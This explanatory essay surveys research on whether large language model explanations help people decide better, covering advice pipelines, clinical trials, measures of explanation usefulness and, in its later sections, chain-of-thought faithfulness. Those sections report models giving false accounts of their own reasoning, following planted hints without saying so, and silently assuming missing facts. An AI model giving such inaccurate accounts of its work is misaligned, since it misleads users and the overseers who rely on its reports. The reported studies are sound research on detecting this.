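# How well large language models explain tasks to people, and whether people then decide better

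## From a model's analysis to a person's decision

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces answers, analyses and explanations in ordinary language. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to give responses that people or automatic checks rate as good. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. People use them to write, to program and to make decisions, such as whether a contract is safe to sign. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* classifies 49% of messages as "asking", which means seeking information or advice, 40% as requests for a piece of work, and 11% as expressing a view or a feeling.

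A model can help a person make a decision in several ways. The simplest is a bare answer ("don't sign"), which the person can only accept or reject. If the model also gives reasons, the person can check them, though they may be wrong or have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer. Instructions demand more of the person, who has to carry out the steps and notice when one has gone wrong. In a conversation, the model can adjust its help when the person points out what was unclear or supplies a fact the model asked for.

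An LLM can explain a task well without helping the person who has to do it decide better. The person can understand the explanation and still do what they had already planned. If the LLM's answer is wrong, a clear, convincing explanation may do more damage than a muddled one. A person can also make the right decision without understanding the explanation, by copying a correct answer.

### Four steps and 100 tenants

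Four things have to happen for a model's analysis to inform a person's decision. The model gets the facts, works out an answer, and puts the answer into words. In the fourth step, the person understands the advice and acts on it.

In an invented example, 100 tenants each have to decide whether to take a landlord to court over a deposit, and each case has a right answer. An LLM with every relevant fact would give the right advice in 90 cases. But the tenants type their own accounts, and some leave out something that matters, such as a clause about cleaning, so the model gives the right advice in 75. The tenants understand that advice in 65 of those cases and act on it in 55.

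A company could truthfully advertise this model as 90% accurate, even though only 55 of the 100 tenants did the right thing on its advice. Improving the model would help less than getting tenants to act on advice they already understood. If the model were right for 98 tenants instead of 90, and the same proportion were lost at each later step, about 60 would do the right thing. If the model stayed the same but every tenant who understood its advice acted on it, 65 would.

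The drop from 90 to 75 has real counterparts. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 undergraduates two minutes with the facts of a real Chinese civil case, took the text away, and had them write to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key details, while the eight others included 68.1% in messages of roughly similar length. The sample is tiny, and people presumably remember their own disputes better than a student remembers a stranger's, but they still have the same trouble knowing which facts matter.

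A good adviser asks about essential facts that a client has left out. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested told the user that something essential was missing in only 4.2% to 7.3% of responses, and went straight to predicting the verdict in more than a third. To measure how much the missing facts mattered, the researchers prepared two versions of a consultation for each of 432 court cases, one with the key facts and one without, and had models predict how the court ruled. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the court and 0 is what chance would give, Claude Opus 5, the best of ten models, scored 0.646 with the facts and 0.431 without them. Letting it ask questions for up to three rounds raised the lower score to 0.518, though another LLM played the client and cooperated fully, which real clients don't always do. In a separate test, the model scored 0.386 when its questions failed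 to bring out the missing facts, lower than if it had asked nothing.

A single missing fact may be harder for an AI system to spot than several. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems ruled on benefit claims. With complete information, four systems got between 75% and 96% of claims right. When critical facts were missing and the right response was to hold off, almost all scored below 35%. When only one fact was missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM recognised the problem just 7% of the time. That is bad for careful users, whose accounts are the most likely to lack only one fact. The user may not notice that anything is wrong, either. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), on people who go to court without a lawyer, cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models assumed a value for the missing fact 41.1% of the time and carried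 on without saying so.

The same loss occurs in financial advice. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) describes a study in which the economist Tim de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 people write requests for financial advice, put the requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated lifetimes of following the answers. The advice was mostly sound. But people with low financial literacy said less about their situation, and the simulated people who followed the answers to their requests were nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60. The simulated people always followed the advice, so ignored advice can't explain the gap.

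Even with all the facts, a model can get the answer wrong, and ten of the tenants would still have had bad advice. It also matters how the facts arrive. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compares complete requests with requests that unfold over several messages. Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the request unfolded over several messages. They tended to guess at a solution early and then rely on it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a mismatch between what the user wants and what the model takes the user to want. Rewriting the user's input before the model answered recovered much of the loss, so the models seem to have had a good part of the ability all along. The models in the 2025 paper are old by now, but Zhang and colleagues tested recent ones, and asking questions recovered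 only part of their loss too.

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted wordings that earlier research had linked to difficulty in reading, such as three nouns in a row, or a lifeless subject with a verb meant for living things ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail"). All nine of the leading and near-leading models used more of these lifeless subjects, and more rare word sequences, than human writers did. Clark and colleagues suspect that training now rewards correct answers and compact text without involving a reader who might get confused. They reproduced the effect in a small model, which began to drop optional words when it was penalised for length, even in some kinds of sentence it had not practised. They did not test readers, so nobody knows how much these features reduce understanding. The problem does look fixable,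 since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on them than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

The last step, where a person takes up the advice or doesn't, is easier to observe. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave its clinicians an LLM tool called AI Consult that comments on possible mistakes in a patient's visit. When Penda's staff audited 100 cases from the first version, they gave 85 of the comments a 4 or a 5 out of 5 and found none unsafe. They also found many cases where the clinician had not heeded correct, usable advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe what came next. Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background and interrupt only for serious problems, and actively promoted it among staff. Clinicians with the new version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it.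 (Penda wrote the study together with OpenAI, whose model the tool used.)

Even then, clinicians often did not follow the advice in full. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in the same network. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice in full 19.5% of the time, in part 57.3% of the time, and otherwise not at all. Some of these departures from the advice were good judgement, since the panel sided with the clinician's choice in 28.4% of cases.

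A better decision may not lead to a better outcome. In the same trial, the clinicians with the tool wrote better treatment plans, but the rate of treatment failure did not differ significantly between the two groups of patients. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found something similar among 2,302 people in the UK. About 75% of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice, but two to three weeks later their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted with it about hobbies.

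### Better than what?

Besides the 55 tenants who acted on right advice, some of the other 45 will have made the right decision anyway, because they distrusted bad advice or had worked the matter out for themselves. If 10 did, then 65 of the 100 final decisions are right, a figure known as joint accuracy. Whether the model helped depends on how many decisions the tenants would have got right with no help, which is their unaided baseline. If the baseline is 50, they got 15 more right with the model, but if it is 70, they got 5 fewer. In either case, they did worse than the model would have done with all the facts.

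*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes human-alone, human-with-AI and AI-alone decisions. Comparing human-with-AI decisions with human-alone decisions shows whether the model helped, and comparing them with AI-alone decisions shows whether some of the model's ability was lost when the person made the decision. A formal measure of usefulness has to specify which of these comparisons counts.

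Researchers usually make these comparisons in experiments, and a few terms recur. Random assignment means chance decides who gets the model's help, so the groups don't differ in any other systematic way. A control group does the task without the help under study. Preregistration means the researchers put their hypotheses and planned analysis on record before they have the results, so they can't later pick whichever measure came out well. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) has all three. Its participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the money to give to a malaria charity, after talking it over with ChatGPT, with another person or with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give.

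In one recent medical trial, doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI assistance than without it, but less accurately than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written cases of kidney disease to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. Doctors without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time. Doctors who saw a suggestion from GPT-5 reached 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The assisted doctors therefore scored 20.3 percentage points above the unaided doctors and 19.6 points below GPT-5.

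The trial also shows that the loss happened when doctors did not adopt correct suggestions. The researchers had written the cases and fixed the suggestions in advance, so no patient could forget to mention something. In 178 instances, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and the doctors corrected themselves in 85 of them. Bentegeac and colleagues call the other 93 a failure of uptake, where uptake means what a person takes in and uses from the model's message. Misplaced trust was hardly a problem, since only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

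Other trials have had different results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found no significant gain among 50 physicians from access to GPT-4, an early model by today's standards. Their control group could use conventional reference material, but the unaided kidney doctors could not, so the two trials measured the effect of AI against different baselines. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they did not test these explanations. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI combined its own assessment with the clinician's and marked where they disagreed, and the clinicians' scores came close to the AI's own.

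| Trial and measure | People without the model | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues: right diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Goh and colleagues: median reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*: average accuracy | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates how well the models would do in everyday use, because they worked from prepared case descriptions. Its figures correspond to the 90 in the tenants' example, not the 75. People using a model can outperform the model alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with ChatGPT-4o named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it. They also did better than the model alone. Researchers call this result complementarity.

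People are sometimes right to reject a machine's recommendation, so a rejection shouldn't always count as a failure. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge saw a recommendation from a risk-scoring formula (not an LLM). Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the judge went against it in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown. But always following the formula would have led to worse decisions, because its recommendations tended to be less accurate than the judge's decisions and it more often recommended cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

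## What makes an explanation useful

When people decide better with a model's help, the improvement may come entirely from its answer rather than its explanation. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a group who see only the answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) included such a group in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people photographs of plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. People without help were right 46% of the time. Those who saw an AI system's answer were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 74% of the time. The answers therefore improved accuracy by 22 percentage points, and the explanations added another six.

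Experiments like this take time and money. Researchers can judge an explanation more quickly and at lower cost by asking readers to rate it, having another LLM rate it, or checking whether readers can use it to predict what the model will answer. An explanation can do well on all of these measures without improving anyone's decisions, though measuring decisions also misses some things.

| Test | What it measures | How an explanation can pass and still fail the reader |
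|---|---|---|
| Reader ratings | How clear, helpful or trustworthy people find the explanation | People like it and follow it to a wrong answer |
| LLM ratings | How good another model judges the text to be | It is thorough and well organised, but too much for a person to take in |
| Predicting the model | Whether people can work out what the model will answer | People know what the model will say, but not whether it is right |
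| Performance | Whether people do the task better | People get the measured task right and come away believing something false |

### Liking an explanation and doing well with it

Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI system in the food experiment and made it wrong on a quarter of the plates. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had supposedly recognised.

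In one version of the experiment, 183 people who already knew the plate's true fat content predicted the system's answer. They trusted the system more when it showed examples, and 62% said they would rather work with that version. In the other version, people judged the plates themselves, and 63% of those who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the system was wrong, these people reached the right answer 63% of the time with examples and only 48% of the time with lists. Choosing the explanations most of them preferred would therefore have made them worse at catching mistakes.

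Overall, though, people did only slightly better with examples than with lists, because the system was usually right, and when it was right they did about equally well with either (78% with examples, 81% with lists). If the system had been wrong half the time, the same figures imply that people would have done six percentage points better with examples. So which kind of explanation is more useful depends partly on how often the model is wrong, which someone rating an explanation usually doesn't know.

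People correctly predicted the system's answer 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation, so the prediction task didn't reveal the difference either. Buçinca and colleagues suspect the reason is effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the system's answer, but when they judge a plate they can skip the explanation and accept the answer. In a small follow-up that fits this idea, eleven people judged the plates while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the examples, as people in the prediction task had.

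An explanation can also get high ratings because it hides something. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. Even without deception, cognitive biases lead people to prefer some types of explanation over others, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes.

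Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, looked for a property of the text or the model that could replace a test with people. They used GPT-3 and two smaller models, all weak by today's standards. Five people answered each question, read a model's explanation and answered again. An explanation counted as useful if the majority was wrong before reading it and right afterwards. Only 18% of explanations met that standard on a set of yes/no questions and 15% on a set of multiple-choice questions. The 18% may overstate how often explanations helped, because anyone who abandons a wrong answer to a yes/no question, for whatever reason, switches to the right one. After reading, the majority was wrong on 35% of the yes/no questions and 55% of the multiple-choice questions.

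Whether a model answered correctly was almost unrelated to whether its explanation was useful. On the yes/no questions, the most accurate of the three models wrote the fewest useful explanations. Similarity to an explanation written by a person predicted usefulness no better. Joshi and colleagues also had people judge eight qualities of the explanations, such as grammar, factual accuracy and whether the text added new information. Most of these were somewhat related to usefulness, but no single quality or pair was enough to predict it.

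One explanation that counted as useful was about whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It put Capone's birth in 1888, eleven years too early, and the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early. The explanation helped readers correctly answer yes, but its false dates could mislead them on the next question about the period. Joshi and colleagues therefore also tested people on new, related questions. Useful explanations generally helped with these too, while unhelpful ones often led people to change answers they had already got right.

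### Michie's criterion

The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard based on new cases in 1988. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes Michie's three grades of programs that learn from data. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also puts what it has learned into explicit symbols, such as written rules. An ultra-strong learner can teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

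Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the ultra-strong grade into a formula:

*explanatory effect = mean score after studying the machine's explanation − mean score after studying the examples alone*

Both averages belong to a particular skill, a particular group of people and a particular set of examples, so the effect does too.

Suppose three people study some solved problems and then get 4, 5 and 6 out of 10 new problems right, an average of 5. Three others study the machine's explanation and get 6, 7 and 8, an average of 7. The explanatory effect is the difference between the averages, 7 − 5 = 2. If the second group had scored 3, 4 and 5, the effect would have been −1, meaning the explanation had lowered scores.

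Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment to show a positive effect of this kind. They invented a chemistry in which students had to work out which substances gave off heat together. The hidden rule had the same structure as "is a grandparent of". Of 22 students who tried to work out the rule from examples, one succeeded, and the other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test. A separate group of 21 students, who read rules that a program had learned from the same examples, averaged 4.33, which is 2.57 points higher. Including the student who found the rule and got full marks would reduce the difference to about 2.3 points, which is still large. The rules were written in a programming language that all the students had studied.

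Michie's criterion is demanding, because the people in the comparison group have also had a chance to learn. By the definition that both papers use, people also have to answer without looking back at the explanation. That makes it a good test of teaching and a rather harsh test of advice. A tenant with one dispute over a deposit can keep the explanation open while deciding, and may never need to handle another case. For that tenant, the relevant comparison is between decisions made with the explanation at hand and decisions made with only the model's answer. (Even for teaching, a test straight after the lesson can't establish retained learning, meaning improvement that remains when the model is no longer available.)

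The criterion is still in use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes ultra-strong learning as a central objective for AI systems that do science, and adds that different scientists may need different explanations. The formula allows for this, since the same text can have a positive effect on one group and a negative effect on another. But it does not account for readers who respond with questions. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) points out that Michie's grades cover only communication from the machine to the person.

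### When an explanation costs too much

Ai and colleagues found both positive and negative effects of explanations in one experiment. They disguised noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for positions that a player could win in one, two or three moves. The researchers turned these rules into explanations made of text and pictures. Their main analysis covered 58 people with middling scores on an initial test. Half saw the explanations during training, and the other half saw similar positions and the correct moves without explanation.

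The explanations helped with wins in two moves. The rule there is to make two threats at once while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one. The explanations made no difference to wins in one move, where a player only has to spot the winning territory. On wins in three moves, people did worse after the explanations than before.

Ai and colleagues explain this by two limits, one on learning a rule and one on applying it. If a rule is too complex for people to take in, they learn only fragments of it and play worse than if they had worked things out for themselves. If applying the rule takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly, the explanation doesn't help, though it need not do harm. Ai and colleagues estimate effort by counting the symbols a program handles while carrying out the rule, then comparing the total with that of a program that solves the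 problem using as little extra knowledge as possible. By this measure, the learned rule for winning in one move saves no effort.

The two limits call for different remedies. A rule that is too complex might still work if the teacher breaks it into smaller lessons, as Ai and colleagues suggest. When following the rule is as much work as solving the problem, it would be better to leave the explanation out. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) keeps the two limits separate, and its experiment doesn't support combining them into a claim that explanations do harm whenever they take more effort than the problem.

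The evidence for the limit on how much people can learn is also thin. The researchers estimated it from what participants wrote about their own moves. Online participants could describe about two parts of a rule and students about four, while the rule for three moves had seven. This estimate comes from the same experiment as the harm it is meant to explain. To test the limit independently, researchers would need to set it in advance and use a different task.

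### Explanations written and scored by LLMs

Turning a program's rules into readable English takes an expert's time, and an LLM could do it in seconds. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn from LLM-written explanations. The lesson was a strategy for finding the one faulty gate that keeps a lightbulb in a circuit dark. A person can connect extra power at a chosen point. If the bulb lights up, the fault lies before that point, and if it stays dark, the fault lies elsewhere. The best first test splits the gates that might be faulty as evenly as possible. With eight such gates, a four-four split always leaves four to check, while a seven-one split usually leaves seven.

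A rule-learning program worked out this strategy from a single circuit. Two small LLMs specialised in code then described the strategy in plain English, and a larger one, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined their descriptions into an explanation. Those two larger models and o3-mini rated the combined explanations higher than ones that a single LLM had written on its own. They also rated explanations produced this way for the Island Game and a sorting task higher than handwritten ones from earlier studies, even though people had learned from some of those.

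The judges also gave good marks to some wrong explanations. One scored 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 even though its method, counting the gates before and after a test point, gives the wrong groups in many circuits. Because of such mistakes, the researchers checked the top quarter of explanations by hand and used only ones they considered technically correct. Factual errors are therefore unlikely to explain the results that followed.

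The analysis covered 144 people, who all practised on circuits and saw feedback on their answers. Of these, 40 had no explanation, 62 read the LLMs' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then tried 15 new problems involving circuits, blocked water pipes, or a search for a number in an ordered list, and was scored on how much their first test would narrow the search. In the preregistered analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly in any of the three domains. The p-values were 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41. A p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the explanations made no difference. By Michie's criterion, neither the LLMs' explanations nor the experts' had a demonstrable effect.

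With groups of 40 to 62 people, the trial could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). An improvement of 0.6 would put the average person with an explanation above about 73% of those without one. If the true improvement were half as big, the trial would miss it roughly seven times out of ten. The result therefore makes a large benefit from the LLMs' explanations unlikely, but a small benefit, no effect and a small harm all remain possible.

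Ai and colleagues then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who did best on their first problem, those given the experts' explanations beat both other groups on circuits by about one standard deviation, while the LLMs' explanations brought no advantage. But the three groups averaged fewer than 20 people each. Only a very large difference can reach significance in groups that small, so one that does is probably an overestimate. In the other two domains, the experts' explanations helped more only when the researchers divided people further by reading time. The advantage appeared among slower readers in the number search, but among quick readers with the water pipes, and then only on the harder problems. There is no obvious reason for that switch, and it could easily be chance. Both groups given explanations also saw highlights in their feedback, which might account for part of their lead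 over people given no explanation. The highlights can't explain why people did better with the experts' explanations than with the LLMs', since both groups had them.

Still, the short explanations may well be better. In three sentences, the experts advise working out the two groups that each test would create and picking the test whose smaller group is largest. The LLMs' version introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and then gives five steps. The judges' criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail, and Ai and colleagues note that none of them penalised explanations for being more complex than the task. To show that length is the problem, though, researchers would have to give people long and short versions by the same writer. Newer models might also do better, especially if asked for three sentences.

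### What a performance score can miss

An explanation can fail to raise scores because it is bad or because there was little to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose three quantities that help distinguish these cases. The first is the best performance any decision-maker could reach with the explanation. The second is how much of that potential is missing from the decisions people already make on their own. The third is how much people actually improve when they receive the explanation in an experiment.

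Suppose nobody could get more than 80% of some decisions right, however good the explanation. If people already get 78% right, the explanation can add at most two points, and an ordinary trial will probably not detect the gain. If they start at 55% and the explanation brings them to 57%, it has also added two points, but they could still improve by another 23. Before inventing the Island Game, Ai, Muggleton and their colleagues ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. They attributed this partly to adults who already knew the game.

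Jessica Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* notes that many explanations only rearrange facts the person already has, for instance by pointing out which ones mattered most to the model. A perfectly rational person would gain nothing from these explanations, but they help real people, who overlook facts or can't combine them all. Their value therefore depends on the reader's limits. An LLM judge has different limits, which is one reason to doubt its ratings of explanations.

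All this assumes that researchers know which decision the explanation should improve. A tenant who asks why landlords have to protect deposits might be thinking of going to court, or might be about to sign a new lease. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests weighting each possible decision by how likely the listener is to face it, but concedes that in most cases the speaker can't list the decisions.

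Researchers can also measure the wrong thing. A commenter on Hullman's post imagines an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. They would do worse on a measure of regret, even though the explanation told them something they cared about. Hullman agreed that an account of explanations should cover cases like this.

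### Whether ratings still matter

An explanation only helps people who read it, and people tend to stop reading what they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI system at all. This is a fair objection to relying on experiments such as the circuit trial, where the participants were paid volunteers and the explanation was part of the task, whereas a busy clinician or a worried tenant can stop reading.

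Suppose one explanation raises accuracy by ten points among people who read it, but only 30% keep reading after the first week. The average gain among everyone offered it is then three points. A more pleasant explanation that raises accuracy by five points and keeps 80% of its readers gains four points on average, so it is more useful. A short experiment in which participants had to read the explanations would have shown a larger gain from the first one.

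If people give up on explanations they dislike, that is a reason to measure performance over a longer period, among everyone who was offered the explanation, including those who gave up on it. Low ratings may help explain why people gave up, but high ratings can't show that those who kept reading made better decisions. If researchers use ratings to predict whether people will keep reading, it also matters when they ask for them. Participants in the food experiments preferred examples when studying the explanations and ingredient lists when making a decision, so the ratings worth collecting are those from people doing the real task.

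## Faithful explanations and plausible ones

People use the word "explanation" for three different things. An account of a task describes how the task works or how to do it, such as the rules for winning the Island Game. A justification gives reasons to believe a particular answer. A report describes how the model itself arrived at that answer. The same text can be a good explanation in one of these senses and a poor one in another.

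In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. A child could learn addition from this explanation, and anyone can follow the steps to confirm the answer. But it was a false account of how Claude had computed the sum. When the researchers traced the computation inside the model, they found that one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The explanation differed from the computation probably because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add in some other way.

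An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces the reader. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for a faithful chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. Replacing a step with its opposite must change the answer. The steps must produce the answer, not just justify one that came from something else. The text must also include every factor that made an important difference. Barez and colleagues require sound reasoning less strictly, because a model can faithfully report bad reasoning.

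In one example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It works out that the long side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and gets 30 cm. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question, the model may answer 32 cm without mentioning where the number came from.

### Can a model report its own reasons?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that faithful reports are impossible. The argument goes roughly like this:

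1. To explain a model's output, in this sense, a text has to reflect the process that produced it, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the numbers it computes along the way).
2. When a user asks for an explanation, the model just runs again and predicts some more text.
3. The new run has no access to information about the process behind the first answer.
4. So the new text can't reflect that process, however much it sounds as if it does.

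Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in one message doesn't help, because the explanation is still more text of the same kind.

The first premise is a definition, so we can accept it. The second is true but does little to support the conclusion, because people also explain their decisions by thinking again with the same brain. The argument depends on the third premise, and there is now evidence against it.

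Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. Lindsey added the difference to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did and that the thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time.

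Another of Lindsey's experiments more directly tests how a model explains its earlier answers. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations that came before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So, contrary to the third premise, what a model writes about an earlier answer can depend on its internal state before that answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports such an intervention.

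It is therefore too strong to say that models cannot do this, but Lindsey stresses that they still usually fail. Noticing a planted concept is also very different from a model reporting why it advised a tenant not to sign a lease.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the third premise. A doctor can often guess which symptoms swayed a colleague without observing the colleague's reasoning. A model might likewise describe its own criteria correctly by guessing what usually matters in similar cases. Sarkar could fairly reply that a good guess isn't a report of how the model reached its answer, but a reader who wants to know what drove the answer would mostly care how often the guess is right.

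### How often explanations are faithful

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the question and seeing how the answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Those models are long obsolete, but in 2025 Chen and colleagues took the same approach with two reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering. They planted hints in the questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

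Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. The models switched 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

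The models usually acknowledged a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%). They less often acknowledged a Stanford professor's opinion (53.9%) or a claim that the model had given the same answer before (35.5%). This pattern is unhelpful for ordinary users, who seldom have access to an answer key but often mention what they, or their doctor, already think.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A second way of scoring the same texts gave 82.6% overall, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the figure from 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. But under both scoring methods, even the best model sometimes did not mention the hint.

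Most people read the answer and not the chain of thought. In a rough keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. A keyword search can't establish that, because a one-line answer leaves out nearly everything. Whatever the reason for the omission, people who read only the answer miss the acknowledgement.

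Hints planted by researchers are an artificial problem, and newer models fall for them less. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried something closer to normal use. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would conclude about a patient who differed in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reveals the criteria the first model used, the prediction should improve. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

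*normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

If the second model predicts 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%. So explanations contain information about what a model will do, but most of the wrong predictions remain uncorrected. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas (6%) and most on diabetes cases (42.8%). For between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predicting models were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car carry on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It let the car carry on, citing the principle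 of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, despite that principle.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3. Most of the gain therefore came from information that a model from another family could also provide, which supports the idea that a well-informed guess can be accurate. The small drop suggests that a model's own explanation also contains a little information about that model that an outsider's explanation lacks.

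Whether they do is disputed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter behaviour, using data about themselves or about each other. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This may be compatible with the result from Mayne and colleagues, who tested the explanations that mostly larger models ordinarily give, not trained yes/no predictions by small models.

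### What makes people believe an answer

None of this would matter much if people could tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 everyday common-sense questions, on which people ought to be hard to sway. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against both the right answer and a wrong one. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued for it by saying that a bedroom is private, and against it by saying that people often share one.

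Five people rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, five after reading the argument against it, and five after reading both, for a total of 3,000 ratings. Palta and colleagues compared these with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no argument. The questions came from two collections, one about social situations and one about general knowledge.

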